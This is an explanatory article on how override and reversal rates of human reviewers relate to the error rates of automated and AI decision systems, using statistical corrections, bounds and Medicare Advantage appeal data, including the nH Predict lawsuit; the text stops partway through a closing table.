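# What override and reversal rates reveal about whether AI decisions are correct

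## What are override and reversal rates, and what are they taken to show?

Override and reversal rates measure how often people undo an automated system's decisions. An override happens when a human reviewer rejects or changes a decision before or while it takes effect. For example, a bank's scoring system might recommend refusing a loan, but the loan officer who reads the file approves the loan before the refusal letter goes out. A reversal happens later, when someone overturns a decision that has already been made, usually on appeal. An insurer's system might refuse to pay for a hospital stay, and the insurer then pays after the patient appeals.

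Organisations can usually produce override and reversal rates easily, because reviews and appeals leave records. Listing the system's wrong decisions is much harder. People therefore often use the share of decisions overturned as a measure of the share that were wrong. They also use it, sometimes in the same document, as a measure of how seriously anyone is checking.

### Four outcomes and three denominators

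Any decision that a person reviews is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either upholds or overturns it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an invented batch of 1,000 reviewed decisions.

| | Reviewer upholds | Reviewer overturns |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision was right** | correct decision stands: 840 | false override: 60 |
| **Decision was wrong** | missed error: 60 | caught error: 40 |

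Reviewers overturned 100 of the 1,000 decisions in this batch, 40 that were wrong and 60 that were correct, so the override rate is 10%. The error rate is also 10%, because the system made 100 wrong decisions, the 40 that reviewers caught and another 60 that they missed. The two rates are equal whenever there are as many false overrides as missed errors, however many there are of each. If every decision is a plain yes or no, the 60 missed errors and 60 false overrides leave 120 people with the wrong answer, compared with 100 if the system had decided alone.

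Two further rates describe the reviewers. Among the decisions put before them, the catch rate is the share of wrong ones they overturn, here 40%, and the false-override rate is the share of correct ones they overturn, here 60 out of 900, or just under 7%. Calculating either rate requires already knowing which decisions were wrong.

All this assumes that a person looked at every decision, which is rarely so. Suppose an insurer's system decides 10,000 claims. Nurses review 1,000 of the decisions before they go out and change 50. Patients later appeal 200 decisions, and an appeals panel overturns 120. Three different figures come out of this:

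- the override rate, overridden decisions divided by decisions a human reviewed, is 5%;
- the reversal rate, overturned decisions divided by decisions appealed, is 60%;
- reversals per decision, overturned decisions divided by all decisions made, come to 1.2%.

A critic of the insurer will quote the 60% and the insurer will quote the 1.2%, and both figures are calculated correctly. Neither is the error rate, which is wrong decisions divided by all decisions. A wrong denial that no nurse reviewed and no patient appealed is not counted in the numerator of any of the three fractions, and patients seldom appeal a payment they should not have received. The 95% reversal rate for denials of nursing-facility care likewise counts only the denials that were appealed.

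The gap between those denominators would matter less if reviewed or appealed decisions were representative of the rest. Selection means that they differ systematically from the rest, and it can happen within a single process. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected with a click because of a low automated score. An override rate from that process would combine careful reviews with rejections made by a click.

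### What counts as wrong

An error rate also needs a standard of correctness. Evaluators can judge a decision by its outcome, such as whether a defendant the court released came back for trial. They can also judge it by whether it followed the rule as written, regardless of the outcome, or by whether a careful expert would have made the same decision on the same file.

These standards can give different answers for the same case. For example, an insurer's system might refuse to cover a scan because the policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy first and the patient has done four. The patient pays for the scan herself, and it shows a tumour. The refusal was right under the policy's rule but wrong judged by the outcome, and careful doctors might have disagreed about it. Two appeals panels reviewing identical decisions would produce different reversal rates if one applied the rule and the other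 considered what the patient needed.

Scores complicate matters further because many systems produce a number, which a threshold turns into a yes or no. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, a prediction is not inaccurate if the organisation intends it as a score rather than a statement of fact. If a borrower with a predicted 20% risk of default does default, that alone does not show the prediction was wrong. Refusing everyone above 15% may still be a bad decision, but the problem would be the threshold rather than the score.

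Some tasks have no settled right answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives the examples of recommending music and judging whether language is toxic. For such tasks, it advises in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), operators need criteria for telling a good decision from a bad one. Without them, an override shows only that the operator disagreed with the system.

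Appeals can introduce evidence that the system did not have. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), states that reviewers of a contested decision must consider both the data the system used and any new evidence from the person affected. A reviewer may therefore reverse a decision that was sound given the data the system had. Whether the original decision counts as an error depends on whether the organisation should have already collected the new evidence.

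### A high rate as a sign of a bad system

People draw two conflicting conclusions from these rates. The more familiar one is that a high rate means a bad system, because if people keep having to correct its decisions, it must be getting a lot of them wrong.

The ICO relies on this reading in its guidance on recording challenges. It tells organisations to log whether each person asked for human intervention or contested the decision, and whether the decision changed as a result. If decisions change regularly, the organisation should consider how to amend the system, perhaps by adding the corrected cases to its training data. If the mistakes are grave or frequent, it should act immediately and, if necessary, suspend the system. The 2026 draft on safeguards makes the point more cautiously, saying that regular changes after challenges "may indicate issues" with the system's performance.

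The softer wording seems right, because the ICO also warns that even a statistically very accurate system will sometimes reach the wrong decision in an individual case, and that organisations should expect many challenges to succeed. The ICO says this may happen because the person is an outlier, unlike the people in the training data, or because the challenge exposes a doubtful design choice, such as sorting ages into bands like 20–39, which can treat people differently from a finer division. Outliers have more reason than most to complain, so a system could handle the great majority of cases well and still have a large share of its appealed decisions overturned.

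### A low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping

The opposite reading is that people who almost never change the machine's decisions may not really be checking them. On this reading, a 97% approval rate for prompts from coding agents (AI programs that write and run software) is worrying, whereas on the first reading it would reflect well on the agents.

The worry matters legally in Europe. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Human involvement takes a decision outside the restriction, but EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that the involvement must be meaningful and more than a token review (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The UK replaced its version of the article in February 2026 and now permits more automated decisions,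 subject to safeguards, but its rules still depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement".

Inadequate human review can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without informing them properly or providing adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal. The reported findings included no override rate, but a company that employs reviewers has good reason to want proof that they review decisions, and a count of overrides is an obvious form of proof.

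Automation bias and deference can both keep override rates low even when the system errs. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong, so the reviewer may never notice the error. Deference is letting a decision stand that one would not have made oneself, by rule or by habit, so the reviewer may see the error clearly and still leave it alone. The EDPS describes what looks like deference under orders in Poland, where an algorithm used from 2014 to 2019 sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in those offices would have reflected the managers' instructions as much as the advisers' opinion of the algorithm.

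Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output. It requires designers of high-risk systems to make it possible for people to oversee the systems effectively and to intervene or halt them. The overseers must also be enabled to stay aware of the bias, as Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security. Article 14 sets no override rate that would count as effective oversight.

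The EDPS comes closer to using a number. It wants outside auditors to examine how far operators depend on a system's output, and it cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS writes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. The figure alone can't answer those questions. If VioGén was wrong in about one case in twenty, alert officers could have produced this rate, but so could officers who overrode one case in twenty for reasons unrelated to risk. The EDPS ends its paper by calling for standard metrics of how well human oversight performs.

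The ICO again provides the plainest official example of treating a low override rate as a warning. It says that analysing how often and why reviewers accepted or rejected the system's output is a key part of risk monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. Routine agreement alone is not enough for this, so an organisation can respond to the concern by showing how its reviewers assessed the outputs. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, also asks for a log of overrides and the reasons for them.

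The ICO's newer text gives less prominence to counting how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Under its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful if a suitably trained reviewer with the discretion and authority to change the decision assesses it against the relevant data before it applies to the person. This must happen for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should record how the human took part, but this part of the draft does not mention how often reviewers disagree. The draft's safeguards page still refers readers to the older AI guidance on human oversight, which contains the advice on counting. In mid-November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the finished guidance as forthcoming.

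### Where the two readings collide

The ICO holds both readings without contradiction because it mostly applies them at different stages. Its 2026 draft distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, which happens afterwards at the request of the person affected. Overrides occur roughly at the first stage and reversals at the second. A low override rate followed by a high reversal rate looks bad on both readings, because reviewers waved through decisions that were then undone on appeal.

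A rise in the override rate within a single stage can be read in two conflicting ways. Suppose a benefits office retrains its reviewers and the rate climbs from 2% to 12%. This could mean that the system has got much worse or that the office has finally started supervising it. A manager who wants a lower rate can get it by improving the system or by pressuring reviewers to override fewer decisions.

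Ghanem proposes interpreting low override rates by comparing them with the machine's measured error rate. He argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing its decisions, even if the process document says otherwise. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but the test is hard to fault if the operator has seen enough decisions and is free to overturn them. If a machine errs independently in 1% of cases, an operator who has reviewed 50 decisions has about a 60% chance of having seen no errors, so the absence of overrides would be very weak evidence that the operator isn't reviewing. After 500 decisions, that chance is below 1%.

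The test is much weaker once the rate rises above zero. The reviewers in the table would easily pass it, with a 10% override rate against a 10% error rate, even though they miss most of the errors and overturn more right decisions than wrong ones. Ghanem also lists the share of deliberately planted faults that the reviewer catches, which would reveal the problem.

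## How does the rate depend on how often the AI is wrong?

The link between the override rate and the error rate is simplest when reviewers look at every decision. Call the error rate e, the catch rate d and the false-override rate f. Wrong decisions make up a share e of the total and reviewers overturn a share d of them, which adds e·d to the override rate. Right decisions make up the other 1 − e and reviewers overturn a share f of those, which adds (1 − e)·f. The override rate O is the sum:

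O = e·d + (1 − e)·f

In the earlier table (e = 10%, d = 40%, f = 6.7%), the two terms are 4% and 6%, which add up to the 10% override rate.

The same formula can be written as O = f + e·(d − f), which is linear in e. Reviewers of a flawless system would still override a share f of its decisions. Each extra percentage point of error raises O by d − f points, or a third of a point for the reviewers in the table.

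Unless reviewers catch every error and never overturn a right decision, O and e are equal at only one error rate, f/(f + 1 − d). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work this out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for AI models that grade other models' answers. The same algebra applies to reviewers, who uphold or overturn decisions much as a grader accepts or rejects answers. The paper's example grader rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so its rejection rate equals the error rate when 25% of answers are wrong. The rejection rate overstates the error rate below that point and understates it above. For the reviewers in the table, O and e are equal at an error rate of 10%.

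An organisation usually knows its override rate (O) but not the AI's error rate, the share of errors its reviewers catch, or the share of right decisions they overturn. The benefits office's override rate, for example, rose from 2% to 12% after it retrained its reviewers. If they caught 60% of errors and overturned 0.5% of right decisions both before and after, the error rate rose from about 2.5% to about 19%. But the override rate would have risen just as much if the error rate had stayed at 10% while retraining raised the share of errors caught from 15% to 75% and the share of right decisions overturned from 0.5% to 5%.

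It's common for d and f to move together like this. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory measures people's ability to tell a signal from noise separately from their readiness to report one. Reviewers who become readier to object, without getting better at spotting errors, will overturn more wrong decisions and more right ones.

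### Twice the errors and fewer overrides

Here are two invented systems, each making 10,000 decisions, all of which go to reviewers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 10% |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 20% |
| False-override rate (f) | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions overturned | 300 | 200 |
| Right decisions overturned | 475 | 90 |
| Total overrides | 775 | 290 |
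| Override rate (O) | 7.75% | 2.9% |

System B makes twice as many errors as System A, but its reviewers override it less than half as often. A buyer who used override rates to compare the systems' error rates would choose System B, the less accurate one.

Only 300 of the 775 overrides of System A are justified. Its reviewers leave 95% of right decisions alone, but right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a 5% false-override rate produces 475 false overrides. If every decision is a plain yes or no, these and the 200 missed errors leave System A with 675 wrong outcomes, up from 500 without review. Review of System B cuts wrong outcomes from 1,000 to 890. System A is the better system and has the higher override and catch rates, but its review does net harm.

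A ranking can also flip like this with real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answer multiple-choice biology questions. Mistral Large then graded their reasoning without seeing the final answers. Gemma was wrong 23.4% of the time and Qwen 28.2%, according to the answer key. But the grader rejected 30.1% of Gemma's responses and only 17.4% of Qwen's, so the more accurate model looked much worse.

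Nearly all of the difference came from f. On a separate set of questions, the grader caught similar shares of the two models' errors (35% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen), but it rejected about 25% of Gemma's right answers and about 1% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, because a model can reach the right letter through poor reasoning, and the answer key contains only the letter.

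### Working back from overrides to errors

Anyone who knows d and f can run the calculation backwards. Subtracting f from both sides of O = f + e·(d − f) and dividing by d − f gives:

e = (O − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. They use it for screening tests, where disease corresponds to an AI error and a positive test to an override. The catch rate corresponds to the test's sensitivity, which is the share of sick people who test positive, and the false-override rate corresponds to the share of healthy people who test positive. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and how to correct it.

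*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to HIV prevalence among pregnant women and girls in an East African survey. Of 225 people who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of about 3.1%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the false-positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV.

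For System A the correction gives (7.75 − 5)/(60 − 5), or 5%, and for System B it gives (2.9 − 1)/(20 − 1), or 10%. Both results match the actual error rates exactly because the calculation uses the true values of d and f.

The formula is unreliable when d is close to f, because dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in f. If an auditor believed that System B's false-override rate was 2% instead of 1%, they would estimate its error rate at 5%, half the true figure. With a false-override rate of 3%, their estimate would be slightly below zero. When d equals f, reviewers overturn wrong and right decisions equally often, so O equals f whatever the error rate, and the formula divides by zero.

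Impossible answers like that are useful because, as Edwards and colleagues point out, they show that the assumed values can't have produced the observed rate. Some users replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, does this for an AI classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.2% whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of cases. A reader who sees only the zero could mistake it for a finding that there was nothing to flag.

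The number of cases with known answers needed to check the reviewers also grows quickly as their accuracy approaches chance. Lee and colleagues consider a grader that is right with the same probability q on good and bad answers. The corrected figure needs at least on the order of 2q/(2q − 1)² such cases to be less biased than the raw one. That is about 3 cases if q is 90% and about 110 if q is 55%.

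An override rate of zero is even harder to interpret. It can mean that the AI made no errors or that the reviewers catch none, and the correction can't distinguish the two. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The reviewer was an automated gate that was supposed to flag faulty conversations. It flagged none of 100, while people reading the same transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

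The gate could not have caught them because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge in the same pipeline noted suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected its output to the gate, which again flagged none.

### When people appeal only some decisions

So far reviewers have looked at everything. Appeals bring in two more unknowns, the share of wrong decisions that people appeal (call it a) and the share of right decisions that they appeal (b). The catch rate and false-override rate now describe only what the appeals panel does with the cases it receives, and the reversal rate becomes:

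R = (e·a·d + (1 − e)·b·f) / (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

Imagine an insurer that issues 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. Patients appeal 40 of the wrong denials and 9 of the right ones. The panel overturns 38 of the 40 and 1 of the 9. The reversal rate is 39 out of 49 appeals, or about 80%, while the error rate is 10%.

The panel in this example has a catch rate of 95%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to its reversal rate gives 82%, the share of appealed denials that were wrong (40 out of 49). The correction removes the effect of the panel's mistakes but doesn't adjust for which denials were appealed, so it can't bring the 82% down to 10%.

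The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. If the insurer introduced a one-click appeal form and patients began appealing 45 of the right denials instead of 9, the panel, working as before, would overturn 5 of them. The reversal rate would fall to 51% (43 out of 85), even though the insurer had corrected no denials. Reversals per decision would rise only from 3.9% to 4.3%.

### What the figures allow if nothing is known about the rest

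Without any knowledge of a and b, it is still possible to say what range the error rate must lie in. The error rate is an average of two others:

error rate = (share reviewed × error rate among reviewed) + (share unreviewed × error rate among unreviewed)

Only the last quantity is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 100%. Substituting each extreme gives the lowest and highest possible error rates. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, proposed this treatment of missing outcomes in 1989. Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the gap between the two bounds always equals the share of cases with no observed outcome.

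If the panel's verdicts are taken as correct, the insurer's error rate is at least 3.9%, its reversals per decision. It would be exactly that if none of the 951 unappealed denials were wrong, and 99% if all of them were. The true rate of 10% falls within this range, but the range rules out almost no other values. A larger sample would not narrow it if the pattern of appeals stayed the same.

Baseball provides a real example in which a machine reviews people's decisions. Under a system new to the major leagues in 2026, teams can challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, and a tracking system decides whether the call was right. According to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, teams challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls in roughly the first three weeks, and 54% of those challenges succeeded. So about 1.4% of all calls were overturned. If the tracking system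 is always right, umpires were wrong on between 1.4% and 98.8% of calls. The challenge statistics alone can't rule out the upper figure, though anyone who watches baseball would reject it based on what they know about umpires.

Statisticians have objected that such ranges are too wide to be useful. According to Manski, William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954 but later played it down for that reason. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, which would put the insurer's error rate at 80%, eight times the true rate. The range of 3.9% to 99% is wide, but it accurately reflects how little can be learned from 49 appeals about the other 951 denials.

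Both ends of the range depend on how accurate the reviewers are. The floor holds if every reversal is right, but the true error rate can be lower if many reversals are wrong. System A's reviewers checked every decision and overturned 7.75%, though only 5% were wrong. The ceiling assumes that reviewers catch every error in the decisions they review. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) works out how the ceiling moves when COVID-19 tests miss some infections. Applied here, if reviewers never overturn a right decision, the ceiling is reversals per decision divided by the lowest plausible catch rate, plus the unreviewed share. With no lower limit on the catch rate, the ceiling is 100%.

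Modest assumptions about selection lower the top of the range. Early in the pandemic, Illinois, New York and Italy had each tested less than 2% of their people, so the worst-case range for the share infected was more than 98 percentage points wide. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) assumed that infection was at least as common among people who had been tested as among those who had not, which seemed safe when doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. Together with an assumption about how often negative results were wrong, this lowered the upper bound for Illinois to about 52%.

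The matching assumption for the insurer is that appealed denials are wrong at least as often as unappealed ones. If the panel is also reliable, the error rate lies between 3.9% and the reversal rate of 80%. Under these assumptions, a reversal rate is a valid upper limit on the error rate, though the limit is often too high to be useful.

Stoye's method can tighten the bound by assuming something about the strength of selection. The odds of appeal are the number of denials that patients appeal divided by the number they don't. If an auditor could justify assuming that the odds for wrong denials are at least ten times the odds for right ones, the insurer's ceiling would drop from 80% to about 31%. In the invented figures, the odds for wrong denials are about 66 times the odds for right ones, but an auditor couldn't learn that from the appeals alone. Manski warns that, in general, conclusions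 become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

### When the rate does track error

A rise or fall in the rate reflects a rise or fall in errors only if cases are selected for review in the same way, reviewers' catch rate (d) and false-override rate (f) stay the same, and d is above f.

Without the last condition, the override rate can fall as errors rise. If reviewers overturned 5% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 20% would lower the override rate from 9.75% to 9%. Someone who had only the override rate would misread the direction of the change in errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that d is above f when it applies the correction to AI graders. Edwards and colleagues note that the correction still works when d is below f, as long as both are known.

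When all three conditions hold, the change in the override rate equals the change in the error rate multiplied by d − f. If System B's error rate fell from 10% to 6%, its override rate would fall from 2.9% to 2.14%. That drop of 0.76 percentage points is less than a fifth of the four-point drop in the error rate. Dividing it by d − f, which is 19% for System B, gives the full four points. This calculation doesn't require knowing f separately, because f adds the same amount to the override rate before and after the change.

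For appeals, reversals per decision depend on e in the same way. They equal e·a·d + (1 − e)·b·f, which is the original formula with a·d in place of d and b·f in place of f, so they rise with e only if a·d is greater than b·f. The reversal rate is a less reliable guide to changes in errors, because those changes also alter the number of appeals it is divided by. If the insurer halved its wrong denials from 100 to 50 and patients and the panel behaved as before, reversals per decision would fall by nearly half, from 3.9% to 2.0%, but the reversal rate would fall only from 80% to 68%. Reversals per decision are therefore the better measure for following an insurer over time.

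Trends within one system are safer to interpret than comparisons between systems because the conditions are more likely to hold. The same reviewers usually see the same kinds of cases under the same instructions from one month to the next. Two hospitals or insurers may differ in all of these, so the gap between their rates may reflect differences in d, f and selection as well as differences in error.

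Correcting both systems' rejection rates with a single d and f can make the comparison less accurate than leaving the rates uncorrected. Fiedler applied the values measured on Qwen's answers to both models. On the biology questions, Gemma's true error rate was 4.8 points lower than Qwen's, but its raw rejection rate was 12.7 points higher, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. On the mathematics questions, the two models had nearly equal error rates and the grader's d − f did not differ clearly between them, yet the raw rates differed by 4.6 points and the corrected rates by 8.9. The correction divides any mismatch in d and f by d − f, so the resulting error is largest when the reviewer is weak.

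Trends can mislead for the same reason if the system changes. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers shifts, as long as the grader's accuracy depends only on whether an answer is right. Reviewers of AI decisions may not meet that condition, because some errors are easier to see than others. For example, suppose a system makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones in every 1,000 decisions. If reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and overturn 1% of right decisions, the override rate is 5.4%. An upgrade then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but raises the subtle ones to 110. Total errors rise from 100 to 120, but the override rate falls to 2.8%. Reviewers still catch the same share of each kind of error, but their overall catch rate drops from 45% to 16%.

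## Are the decisions that get challenged like the rest?

In US health insurance, the decisions people challenge differ greatly from the ones they don't. Medicare Advantage illustrates this well because it has both published appeal statistics and an independent check of a random sample of denials. In 2024, 33 million mostly older Americans used its taxpayer-funded private insurance plans instead of the government's own Medicare programme.

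Nearly all of these plans require prior authorisation for some expensive care, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. In 2024 insurers decided nearly 53 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

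That works out at about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so insurers reversed roughly 9% of all their denials. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials. If every appeal reached the right result, the share of denials that were wrong could be anything from 9% to 98%.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 67% for 2025. This is much lower than the 2024 figure, but the two come from different data. The 2024 figure pools the counts that Medicare Advantage insurers send to the government. For 2025, KFF collected percentages that six large insurers, with 69% of enrolment, had posted on their websites. Those percentages leave out urgent requests, for which insurers can choose whether to report appeal results. Under government guidance, the new figures should also include outside reviews, whereas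 the older ones cover only appeals to the insurer.

The averaging also differs. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so KFF weighted each insurer's reversal rate by its membership. If one insurer overturns 810 of 900 appeals (90%) and another of equal size overturns 40 of 100 (40%), pooling their appeals gives a reversal rate of 85%, but averaging by membership gives 65%. Kaiser Permanente may have pulled the 2025 figure down this way. It overturned 40% of appealed denials that year, and in 2024 its members had appealed 1.6% of their denials, the lowest share of any insurer KFF examined. The published percentages are not enough to work out how much of the fall from 81% to 67% was real.

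### Nursing-facility denials

In June 2026, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, often after a hospital stay. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

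Out of every 100 denials, insurers reversed about 17 on appeal, upheld one and received no appeal for the other 82. If the appeal results were correct, between about 17% and 99% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

HHS OIG wrote that the 95% rate "indicates that some enrollees were initially denied medically necessary care" and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. The wording is careful, since the figures support "some" but not "most". A much lower rate would support the same conclusion, and HHS OIG used nearly the same words about lower rates in a companion report on the same insurers and month, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The insurers in that report overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities.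 For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processed half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. HHS OIG doesn't report what share of naviHealth's denials were appealed, so it isn't possible to calculate bounds for its denials alone.

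The 97% overturn rate has attracted attention because naviHealth developed nH Predict, an algorithm at the centre of a lawsuit. naviHealth issued nearly 60% of the denials, judging by its share of requests and its denial rate. If patients appealed the same share of everyone's denials, insurers overturned roughly 92% of the appealed denials that came from elsewhere. Other insurers and contractors may use algorithms of their own, and HHS OIG's summary does not mention AI, so the gap between 97% and 92% is very weak evidence about nH Predict.

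UnitedHealth's own insurance plans overturned 99.7% of their appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Accurate reviewers would produce that rate if almost every appealed denial was wrong, but so would reviewers who granted nearly every appeal without much regard to its merits. Insurers may have reason to concede appeals to avoid outside review. Because the plans upheld almost none of the appealed denials, there is little evidence of whether their reviewers could tell a wrong denial from a right one.

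### From a reversal rate to a "90% error rate"

The best-known claim about the accuracy of an insurance algorithm comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth in Minnesota. In November 2023 the estates of two former members, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, alleged that the company had used an algorithm called nH Predict to wrongly cut off the members' care. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate".

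The plaintiffs allege that over 90% of claim denials "are reversed" through the insurer's appeal process or by federal administrative law judges, and that this shows the "blatant inaccuracy" of nH Predict. They allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) keeps the 90% figure and also alleges that insurers reverse over 80% of appealed prior authorisation denials.

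The plaintiffs in the same complaint also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, which would not show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The 0.2% figure is doubtful here because it comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different kind of insurance. Patients appeal a far larger share of Medicare Advantage denials, but still only a minority.

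The claim also conflates the model's predictions with coverage decisions. nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay and sets a target discharge date. To measure its error rate, someone would have to compare those predictions with how long patients needed care, and decide how many days off counts as wrong. A reversal shows only that the insurer or a judge changed a coverage decision, which may have followed the prediction closely or hardly at all.

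Lokken's case would have lowered the reversal rate. He broke his leg and ankle at 91, and UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing care in July 2022, after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy. The company rejected his family's appeal. If the plaintiffs are right about his care, the denial was an error that would appear in the appeal statistics as a sound decision.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies that the model has a 90% error rate and says the reversal figure appears to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just its own plans. In the parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), it maintains that physician medical directors, not AI, made the disputed decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services arm, told Becker's that the company does not use the tool to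 make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

No court has ruled on any of this. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims and let two contract claims continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court could decide the case on that point without establishing how many denials were wrong.

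The evidence may become clearer because in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, why the company developed it and how its internal AI review board oversaw it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) lets the company withhold the model's data, rules and source code. The judge postponed the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

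### What a random sample found

Checking a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone complained about them, can show how often denials are wrong. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports such a check for 15 of the largest insurers, which together had nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members. The auditors listed every denial these insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and drew 250 prior authorisation denials at random, taking set numbers from larger and smaller insurers. Three of the 250 turned out to be ineligible.

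Medical billing experts first checked each denial against the coverage rules the insurer had cited. When the answer depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records. If the physician thought the care was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case and had to agree that the care was necessary. A billing expert then checked whether the request also met Medicare's administrative rules.

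HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. The government's own Medicare programme would probably have approved them. In that same year, according to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and insurers overturned 81.6% of those. Scaled to 1,000 denials, the two sets of figures look like this:

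| Out of 1,000 denials in 2019 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or providers appealed | 75 | KFF |
| Insurers overturned on appeal | 61 | KFF |
| Met Medicare's coverage rules | 133 | HHS OIG |
| Met the rules, and insurers reversed them within three months | 28 | HHS OIG |
| Met the rules, and insurers had not reversed them by then | 105 | HHS OIG |

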